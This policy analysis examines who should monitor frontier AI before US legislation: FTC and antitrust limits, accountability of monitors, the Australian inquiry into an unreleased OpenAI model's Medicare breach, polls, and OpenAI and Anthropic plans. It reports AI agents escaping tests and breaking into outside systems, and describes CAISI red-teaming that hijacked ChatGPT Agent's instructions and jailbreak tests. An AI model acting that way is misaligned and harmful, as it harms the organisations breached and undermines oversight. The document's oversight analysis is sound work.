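The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It can demand documents and written answers, and go to court if a company refuses. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that an inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Voluntary safety promises can gain some legal force once a company advertises them. If a company falsely tells customers that outsiders test every model before release, the FTC could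 treat the claim as deception.

The FTC's powers are a poor substitute for a right to inspect models. Investigations often take months or years, and the agency usually cannot seek fines for a first offence, only for breaking an order it has already obtained. It must also connect the conduct to consumers, which is easier for a misleading advertisement than for an agent that escapes during an internal test. Prosecutors may be better able to act on an escape. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers. But the main hacking statute requires intentional access, so it may not cover a developer that did not intend the break-in.

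### Contract, consent and publicity

An expert body outside government needs the company's consent to begin. The two sides can agree how early testing starts, whether the evaluators see the model without its safeguards, and who can withhold the report. A non-profit such as METR can negotiate these terms as soon as it has staff and money, as can an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company). Anthropic gave several private organisations, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government access to Fable 5, and reported that they and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

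Suppose the company ends a charity's access two weeks before a release, after a worrying early result. The charity can sue if it has a binding contract, but American courts usually award money for a broken contract and rarely order a party to carry it out. Losing the chance to run tests costs the charity little money, and the model may be on sale long before a judge decides. The charity can publish its early result, unless it has given the company a veto, and it can alert customers and regulators by announcing that the test has stopped. After the release it can buy access like any other customer, under the terms of service, but it will not see the training records or the version without safeguards.

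Under a memorandum of understanding, CAISI has no more right to a company's model than a charity would, but its parent department can threaten export controls, and other agencies can threaten the company's government contracts. A charity can only make it embarrassing for the company to withdraw access. The embarrassment may be enough to deter a company that is about to sell shares or depends on cautious corporate customers, but it is likely to matter less to one that expects its users not to care.

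Governments can also end an expert body's testing, even when the company consents to it. The letter of 12 June covered any foreign national anywhere, so on its face it barred non-American staff at Britain's AI Security Institute from a model they had helped to test.

Outside experts have the most freedom when they publish. The First Amendment protects an American charity's right to publish research, and anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Federal officials work under tighter rules, since disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority is a crime and the June order relies on a classified test. Outside findings can also lead the government to act. Amazon researchers had no power over Fable, but their report of a weakness in it prompted the restriction. Commerce, which had that power, apparently acted before its testers had fully examined the finding.

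### Handing official powers to a private body

Having an expert body set rules and the government enforce them would take a new law. American financial regulation has a similar arrangement. FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers, writes and enforces rules under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Congress gave the SEC power to approve FINRA's rules, review its penalties and remove its officers. Few federal agencies have comparable powers over a private regulator, and none has them over one for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body would need a similar law to bind companies that had not joined.

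In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may take information and advice from outside bodies, but may not let them make decisions that Congress assigned to the agency unless Congress has allowed it.

The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give to private bodies, under the private non-delegation doctrine. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The same court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the case, because the firm was likely to win its argument that a private body cannot wield such power alone. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's wider powers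 undecided.

The Supreme Court was more accommodating in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and telecommunications firms pay charges based on the estimate. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides.

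On this reasoning, private experts could test a model and recommend a halt, as long as a public official with authority to order a halt could reject the recommendation before it took effect. A law that let experts stop a release by themselves, with a government review weeks later, would raise the problem in *Alpine*. The limit applies to government power, so it affects companies that agree by contract to follow an expert body's decisions much less, though they face antitrust law.

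### Agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if several leading developers agree to delay theirs, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, and a court may treat the agreement much like one to limit output. Arranging the delay through an expert body does not remove this risk if each company joins on the understanding that the others will wait too.

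A safety motive may not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Informal approval from officials does not protect companies either, as the court had said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil prices. If a president merely encouraged AI companies to slow down together, customers could still sue them for three times their losses.

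The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Severity depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. Sharing a scale while each company decides its own response is much safer legally than agreeing not to release any model above a certain score. The companies can also lobby together for a law that requires delays, because antitrust law generally exempts joint petitions to government.

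Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must find that a less restrictive agreement would not work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a joint slowdown in AI. Officials would sponsor and supervise any such agreement, so experts would not lead it alone.

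If the US government sets up outside experts as an advisory committee, it has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act normally requires a charter, balanced membership, a government officer at every meeting and meetings open to the public, with exceptions for matters such as classified information. These rules delay the start by weeks or months, and the committee can usually only advise. Officials can avoid the Act by hiring the experts as government employees, but the experts then lose their independence from political leaders. Officials can also avoid it by reading what an independent charity has chosen to publish.

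### What each kind of leader can do now

| Function | Government-led body | Expert-led body | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Can ask, and can draw on FTC demands where consumer law applies | Can use public material and whatever companies or employees share | A regular duty to report to the monitor |
| Test models | By agreement, with pressure from export controls and contracts | By agreement; freely for open-weight models | A right of access before release |
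| Investigate incidents | Can compel evidence if consumer or criminal law applies | Only with the company's cooperation | Power to obtain logs and interview staff for safety reasons |
| Publish findings | Yes, except trade secrets and classified material | Yes, within any confidentiality agreement | A right to publish despite a company's objection |
| Recommend changes | Yes | Yes | A duty on the company to respond |
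| Stop a release | Sometimes, through export controls or pressure, on disputed legal grounds | Only by persuasion | A clear power to order a halt, with criteria and an appeal |

Experts can therefore lead the testing and publish the findings now, if the companies cooperate. Officials are better placed to act when a company refuses, and only they can force a halt. But the export powers they used in June are poorly suited to that. Commerce could restrict who used Fable and Mythos, but its letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from training or testing the models. Congress would have to grant the power to halt a dangerous training run or internal test, such as the test during which the Hugging Face break-in occurred.

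## Accountability of an interim body

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without giving details of its evidence. A charity can be just as hard to question if it finds something alarming in a model and tells nobody.

People often use "accountability" to mean good conduct in general. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives the word a narrower meaning. An actor, such as an official or an agency, is accountable to a forum, such as a minister, a court or a parliament, when:

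- the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement;
- the actor may face consequences.

Accountability requires only that consequences be possible. They can include bad publicity as well as fines and dismissals, and someone other than the forum hearing the account may impose them. For instance, many national auditors can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the minister. The obligation to explain can also be voluntary, as when an organisation commissions an audit of itself. A monitoring body without a statute can therefore accept duties that no law imposes, although it can usually drop them too.

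Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, independence and legitimacy. A charity that posts all its test results online is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody can question its director or do anything about a bad test. A judge is independent because no minister can dictate a ruling, but is also accountable because judges have to give reasons and an appeal court can reverse their decisions. Legitimacy is an accepted right to do the job. A newly elected president has a strong claim to choose who monitors AI, even if his appointees then refuse to answer questions.

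### Forums that exist before a statute

The table compares the forums that could question three kinds of American monitor today.

| Forum | Government task force | Research charity | Company-paid auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislatures | Elections, hearings, budget | Hearings and subpoenas | Hearings and subpoenas |
| Courts | Some claims, limited by government immunity | Contract and negligence claims | Contract and negligence claims |
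| Auditors and inspectors general | Inspector general, if its department has one | State attorney general, mainly on the use of money | None with a duty to check its AI work |
| Professional peers | Can check unclassified results | Can check published results | Can check results if the client allows publication |
| Funders | Congress | Donors | The company under audit |
| Press | Leaks and records requests | Leaks and interviews | Leaks and interviews |

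Voters and legislators have the most power over a government task force. In Britain, civil servants answer to a minister who answers to Parliament, so MPs can question the minister responsible for the AI Security Institute. Congress can question officials directly, and it can subpoena a charity or an auditing firm. It may get documents from a charity more easily than from the White House, because a president can claim executive privilege, the right to keep some advice confidential. The majority party usually controls a committee's subpoenas, so Democrats will be able to issue them from January.

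Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. But AI monitoring has few such standards. A judge can decide whether a charity broke a contract, but no federal law sets a deadline for a monitor to report a dangerous model.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal departments who can examine internal records and report to Congress. The Commerce Department has one who can investigate CAISI, whereas a task force run from the White House may have none. But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

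Professional discipline is weak for all three bodies. AI evaluators, unlike doctors, have no licence that they could lose for bad work. Their peers can repeat a test and criticise it, provided the monitor publishes enough detail.

A body that answers to several forums may receive conflicting judgements, because each forum applies its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Members of a congressional intelligence committee might praise a task force for keeping a finding secret, while reporters condemn it for the same decision.

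### A monitor that stays silent

Suppose that in March a monitoring body tests an unreleased model and finds that the model has broken into a computer outside the test. The developer knows, but the body tells nobody else. In May, after its release, the model breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the hospital has to cancel operations.

If the body is a government task force, its officials may have kept quiet because the finding was classified or because the White House wanted the release to go ahead. A staff member could tell an inspector general or a congressional committee. Reporters could request the records, but officials can withhold classified material and trade secrets, and requests often take months. Once the story is out, Congress can demand testimony, but that could start a long dispute over executive privilege. The hospital would struggle to sue, because the federal government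 is largely immune from claims about its officials' policy judgements. The president can dismiss the head of the task force the same day, but he may have wanted the finding kept quiet. Congress can remove a senior official only by impeachment, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to convict.

A charity is more likely to have withheld the finding because of a confidentiality agreement or fear of losing access to the next model. No inspector general can examine its files. The finding could still come out if an employee talks. It could also come out if the hospital sues the developer, because American courts let a claimant demand relevant documents from people outside the case. Congress can subpoena the charity's director. The trustees can dismiss the director, and donors can threaten to stop giving if they don't. But the trustees may have approved the silence, and outsiders cannot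 easily replace them unless a state attorney general persuades a court that they broke their legal duties.

An auditor paid by the developer may have fulfilled its contract by reporting its findings only to the developer. The developer can demand a fuller explanation and hire someone else next time, but it has little reason to do either, since the auditor's silence let it release the model on schedule. The hospital could obtain the audit report through a lawsuit, and might also sue the auditor if it can persuade a court that the auditor owed it a duty of care. Congress can call the audit firm's managers to testify, but only the firm's owners can remove them. The public is worst placed here because the only party that regularly questions the auditor is the developer, which gained from the auditor's silence.

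The evaluator and the developer could also blame each other. The evaluator could say it expected the developer to fix the fault, and the developer could reply that the evaluator never objected to the release. Bovens calls a similar difficulty inside large organisations the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. Bodies that hold organisations to account often respond by holding the head responsible for everything, though he considers it morally fairer to judge each person by their own contribution. A monitor could make individual contributions easier to judge by naming in advance who must report a serious finding and by when.

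None of the forums is likely to ask questions before May, because only the body and the developer know there is anything to ask about.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian parliament faced a similar problem in 2026, although there an AI company, rather than a monitor, had stayed silent. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

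The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre. Officials then briefed a minister, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of the breach later, according to a BBC report relayed in Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Emails and text messages about the case show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese made the breach public in late September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

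On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI. Its 12 members are Labor, Liberal and independent MPs and senators, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They obtained several things from him:

- An explanation of the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.
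- An admission that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.
- Promises to notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and to review tests going back to November 2025. Kwon said that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours the week before.
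- Public support for a law that would make companies report such incidents.

Sam Altman declined to appear before the Australian committee, which had no practical way to compel an executive who stays in the United States. Its members had to rely on OpenAI's own account when Kwon said that the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told them that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar case in Australia, which they also could not check during a hearing. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies could still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, so the committee could not punish the delay as a breach of a reporting duty.

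The hearing included the explanation, questions and judgement in Bovens's definition of accountability. The judgement came from the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, who called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The consequences for OpenAI at that stage were informal, mainly a public apology and damage to its reputation.

A rapid review that the government ordered may have stronger consequences. In November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting within set deadlines, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays The Guardian. Another recommendation asks officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, and the government plans to introduce legislation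 in 2027. The hearing may have helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but Albanese had already publicly criticised the delay by the time the hearing took place.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls in the United States give some support to expert leadership, but the results depend heavily on the question. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked who should run advanced AI systems. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked whom people trust to provide guardrails. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which level of government should lead on regulation, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked who should settle disputes about safety.

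| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025, 2,000 US adults | As AI grows more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Fathom | 28 August–4 September 2025, 2,036 interviews | How much do you trust each group "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails"? | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal agencies 42% |
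| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 US adults | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead on regulating" AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Who should generally have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

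Fathom's result is the best evidence for expert leadership, and it holds across parties, with 59 per cent of Democrats, 56 per cent of Republicans and 48 per cent of independents trusting the experts. Only 35 per cent of respondents trusted elected officials in Washington. However, Fathom described the experts as "independent" and as including people from groups that represent the public interest. Respondents might have trusted them less if they had known who would appoint and pay them. Only 22 per cent trusted the experts a lot, barely more than the 20 per cent who trusted the companies a lot.

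Fathom repeated the survey in the spring of 2026. Its *AI Governance* reports that trust had risen to 71 per cent for independent experts, 61 per cent for technology companies and 51 per cent for federal agencies. People usually see these groups as rivals, so such large rises for all three could partly reflect changes in the survey, and the ranking is probably more reliable than the size of the increase. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from companies, but it promotes independent verification of AI and therefore has an interest in the result.

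The other polls do not contradict Fathom's, because none of them offered independent experts as an answer. Sargent and colleagues also asked about operating AI systems, which is a different job from monitoring the companies that build them. Their respondents strongly favoured monitoring itself, with 78 per cent rating its importance at 6 or more out of 10.

Within a week of the order restricting Anthropic's models, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. In the same poll, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a risky one. Many people must therefore want both outside testing and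 a government veto, which fits a hybrid better than leadership by either side alone.

Party politics also affects these answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a survey on 17–23 February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans are divided. Some of this gap is probably a judgement on the Republican president, and it may reverse under a Democrat.

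An expert body might also soon lose some of its cross-party support if it delayed a popular product. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI itself was not a polarised issue.

Public trust doesn't make a body accountable, because people can trust it without knowing much about it. Accountability requires someone with the standing to ask questions and a realistic prospect of consequences. In the March example, public trust in the charity could have risen all through April because nobody knew what it had found. But elected officials, whom Fathom's respondents trusted least, can subpoena the charity's director.

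### Can a monitor be both independent and accountable?

Some people argue that a monitor has to give up accountability to gain independence. A minister who can dismiss a director for a careless report can also do so for an unwelcome one, but removing that power protects careless directors as well as honest ones. The threat of dismissal alone can influence a director, since, as Bovens notes, officials often anticipate criticism and adjust their policies in advance.

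Independence and accountability conflict less than it seems, because a body can be independent of one party and accountable to another. A charity can be free of White House direction and still answer to Congress, and an auditor can be free of its client's direction and still answer to a court. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which means explaining a decision afterwards, from control, which includes giving orders beforehand. A legislature can therefore let a monitor decide which models to test and then require it to defend the choice.

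Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that good rules can supply both qualities. They are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. They recommend that AI companies create independent bodies with funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. They also recommend that the company be required to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors, because shareholders can override it, its trustees serve one-year terms, and its governing agreement is secret.

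The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions that required Meta to leave up or take down posts. Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's count. This suggests that a company can accept real limits without a statute, though Meta loses far less by removing a post than an AI company would by delaying a flagship model.

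The record contains more evidence about the board's independence from Meta than about its accountability. Yoshino and Lemos want an oversight body to control its own membership. If the members also have guaranteed funding and fixed terms, few outsiders could impose consequences on them. Published reasons help critics find mistakes, but publication alone provides only transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability.

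Fixed terms, published reasons and appeals would each have limited effect on the body that stayed silent in March:

- A fixed term would protect a director who wanted to report the finding. It would also protect a director who hid it, unless the rules made concealment a cause for removal.
- A duty to publish reasons applies once the body announces a decision, so a director could avoid it by treating the finding as unfinished work.
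- An appeal would let the developer challenge an unfavourable finding. The hospital could not appeal against a decision that it had never heard of.

These protections suit a body that issues decisions, and they would have given Anthropic a way to contest the June restriction. They do much less about failures to act. An interim body could reduce that risk by agreeing to send every serious finding, within 48 hours, to a second recipient that neither pays it nor appoints its head. A charity might choose an inspector general, and a task force might choose a congressional committee whose members can read classified material. The recipient would have no say in the monitor's conclusions, but would know in March that there was something to ask about. A charity or auditor would have to get the developer to agree to this exception in their confidentiality terms before testing starts.

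## Government leadership

The argument that government should lead the monitoring before a statute exists has four steps:

1. Decisions about frontier AI are political, because they weigh risks to some people against benefits to others.
2. Only the government has certain classified knowledge, and only it can force a company to cooperate.
3. Officials answer to elected leaders, who answer to voters.
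4. The government has these advantages already, so it should take the lead now.

Two leading AI companies accept much of this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for developers to answer to a government agency that can act on test results.

### Risk, secrets and votes

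Suppose tests show that a model would slightly reduce the time a trained biologist needs to make a dangerous virus, and would also speed up vaccine research. Scientists can measure both effects, but their measurements don't settle how much extra danger is worth accepting for earlier vaccines. The people who would face the danger have a strong claim to decide that through their representatives.

Critics reply that most of a monitor's daily work is measurement. Winning an election does not teach a politician how to tell whether a model can break into a hospital network, and it may give them a reason to prefer a convenient answer. Defenders of government leadership respond that testers also make value judgements, such as how much evidence of danger is enough. However, a minister can make those choices before the test and then not interfere with the results. Because the decisions are political,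 there is a good reason for politicians to control the agenda and any action against a company, but a weaker reason for them to control the findings.

It also matters which politicians decide. Without a statute, the American president can act before Congress agrees, even though members of Congress also represent voters. Most respondents to Verasight's survey wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky model, while Trump opposed new regulation. A president's decision may therefore be a poor guide to what voters want on this issue.

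The claim about classified knowledge is strongest for weapons. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, to test whether its models reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. A private tester could not do this alone, because much of the information needed to judge an answer is secret. OpenAI says the government also has secure computers, specialists in chemical and biological defence, and links with foreign governments that no company can copy.

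Officials can share secrets with outside scientists by giving them security clearances, so the government does not have to run every test itself to use what it knows. Much of what a monitor needs is not a state secret. To understand the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator needed OpenAI's logs more than intelligence reports. No law on frontier AI entitles officials to those logs, and the government's export powers work better against a product on sale than against a model still being tested.

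Few voters choose a president for his policy on model testing, and voters cannot judge findings that officials keep secret. Elections still put some pressure on officials. AI became a volatile issue in the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, though much of the anger concerned data centres and electricity prices. From January, the Democrats who won can demand documents from officials. But voters could not judge the White House task force on its work, because it adopted its charter 19 days before the vote and will not report until 2027. Trump cannot run again, so voters will not be able to vote him out over its findings.

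Someone could accept all of these points and still want officials to wait for a law that sets out their powers and limits. But the companies would decide alone in the meantime. A future agency will also need trained staff on its first day, and they take time to find. Both are good reasons to start testing early, but much weaker reasons to restrict a product without published criteria, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic's Fable 5.

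### Two companies' plans for a federal monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans in June 2026 that give the government a central role. They disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the models? | CAISI, before public release, once it has enough staff and equipment | The developer and an independent evaluator, with a government agency possibly taking over later |
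| Can the government stop a release? | No, it can only recommend changes | Possibly, through one of several options |
| What if the evaluation is late or inadequate? | If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty | The agency could seek a penalty or a ban on further releases |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures |

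Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would fund CAISI and make it permanent, and CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation, publish the findings and explain how they responded, but they would still decide whether to release the models.

The deadline would make CAISI's evaluations depend heavily on its budget. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could go ahead if CAISI were late for any reason, including a shortage of staff or computers. A president or Congress could then weaken the evaluations by underfunding CAISI, without formally ending them. OpenAI has a fair reason for the deadline, since a slow agency could otherwise hold back a harmless model indefinitely. It also asks for more funding and faster hiring.

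Anthropic's plan covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It offers legislators a set of options for blocking or deterring dangerous models. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
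- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that legislators could guard against abuse by requiring the agency to go to court for these penalties. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure that lapses unless a court upholds it.

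Another suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would need one of the four grounds, so officials who disagreed with a reassuring evaluation could block the model only if they found fault with the evaluator or the process. Under this hybrid, outside experts would judge the evidence and officials would act on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than his company's list of options and wants the agency to have the power to block releases from the day it opens.

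Each company has an interest in its own plan. OpenAI would get an evaluation that cannot stop a release and that ends on a fixed date, and one federal law in place of several state laws. Anthropic sells its models partly on their reputation for safety, so it may expect a power to block dangerous releases to hurt its competitors more than it hurts Anthropic. It also proposes that the agency must not disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. That rule would help Anthropic, which the Defense Department labelled a supply chain risk in February.

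Both plans would also constrain the companies. OpenAI accepts annual audits and penalties for breaking the rules, and Anthropic could have its own models blocked. Their agreement that an outside body should evaluate the most capable models is better evidence than each company's support for features that would give it an advantage.

Neither plan deals well with the incidents disclosed later that summer. OpenAI would require reports of incidents "involving deployed models", but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Anthropic would require a report within 15 days, and its definition covers stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test, and loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. Unauthorised access to three organisations' computers, with nobody hurt, might not qualify.

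Most of these powers require legislation, but a president could carry out parts of OpenAI's plan immediately by ordering other departments to lend CAISI their weapons specialists, data and secure computers. Agencies could also stop using frontier systems that nobody has evaluated, as OpenAI recommends.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain is the best example of a government setting up a technical monitor quickly. Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently argued for slowing the race to build more powerful AI, was appointed chair in June and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

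In his first progress report, that September, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. The taskforce recruited quickly from universities and AI companies, and by the end of October its researchers had a combined 150 years of experience in the field. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ministers could therefore draw on outside expertise and classified knowledge within months, without a new law.

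The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments should test models before release, but they made no binding commitment to allow it. By spring 2024, several of them had still not given the institute an unreleased model.

Access later improved. The British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American testers got past the safeguards they examined in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes published their results in November, about four weeks after customers could start using the model. Neither institute had the power to delay the release.

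By 2026 the British institute was testing Fable 5, but it still needed the company's permission. Government leadership had secured money and skilled people faster than a right to access models.

The institute has also survived a change of government without a statute. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious security risks rather than bias or freedom of speech. People concerned about biased models could reasonably call this a loss, and ministers needed only an announcement to make the change. But the testing staff stayed, and the institute continued to study cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

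### CAISI's record

The American institute began in much the same way. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards for American industry. The institute has since had more trouble with its leadership and funding.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Commerce announces the US AI Safety Institute |
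| February 2025 | The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, leaves |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| April 2026 | Officials hire a new director and dismiss him within days |
| July 2026 | His replacement, Chris Fall, resigns |
| August 2026 | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing reports on AI systems |
| By November 2026 | It has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

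Fall's departure left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director was still filling in as head in November, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries an Associated Press (AP) investigation. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, although most of the companies it tests are based in the United States.

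CAISI has nevertheless done useful technical work. In July 2025 its testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. The testers combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, which let them take over computers the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that its engineers fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate, since the fix was quick and did not delay an important release.

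In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its testers used a common jailbreak to make overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

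In its AI plan, published two months earlier, the Trump administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for this kind of political influence. Elected leaders chose a question and scientists answered it, which is how a government-led body is supposed to work. This political direction doesn't make the jailbreak results wrong. But critical findings about a Chinese company do the administration little harm, so they are weak evidence that CAISI could publish equally damaging findings about an American company the White House wanted to support.

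PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials anonymously described the arrangement to the AP. Critics quoted in the story feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

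Both could happen, and a change in reporting lines does not prove that anyone altered a result. The centre no longer publishes its methods and scores, so outsiders cannot check them for signs of interference and have to rely on former officials willing to speak to journalists.

La Nación contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency can buy a new car from a dealer and test it without the maker's permission. CAISI can likewise test a released model, but it needs the developer's consent for access before release, and an unfavourable report may make the next developer less willing to give it. A government monitor can therefore have reasons to withhold unfavourable findings even if no politician tells it to.

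### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Four officials lead it, and David Sacks, an outside participant, will lead a study of AI risks.

| Leader | Other position | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | Runs a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross |
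| Emil Michael | Defense Department's head of technology | Reporting and response |
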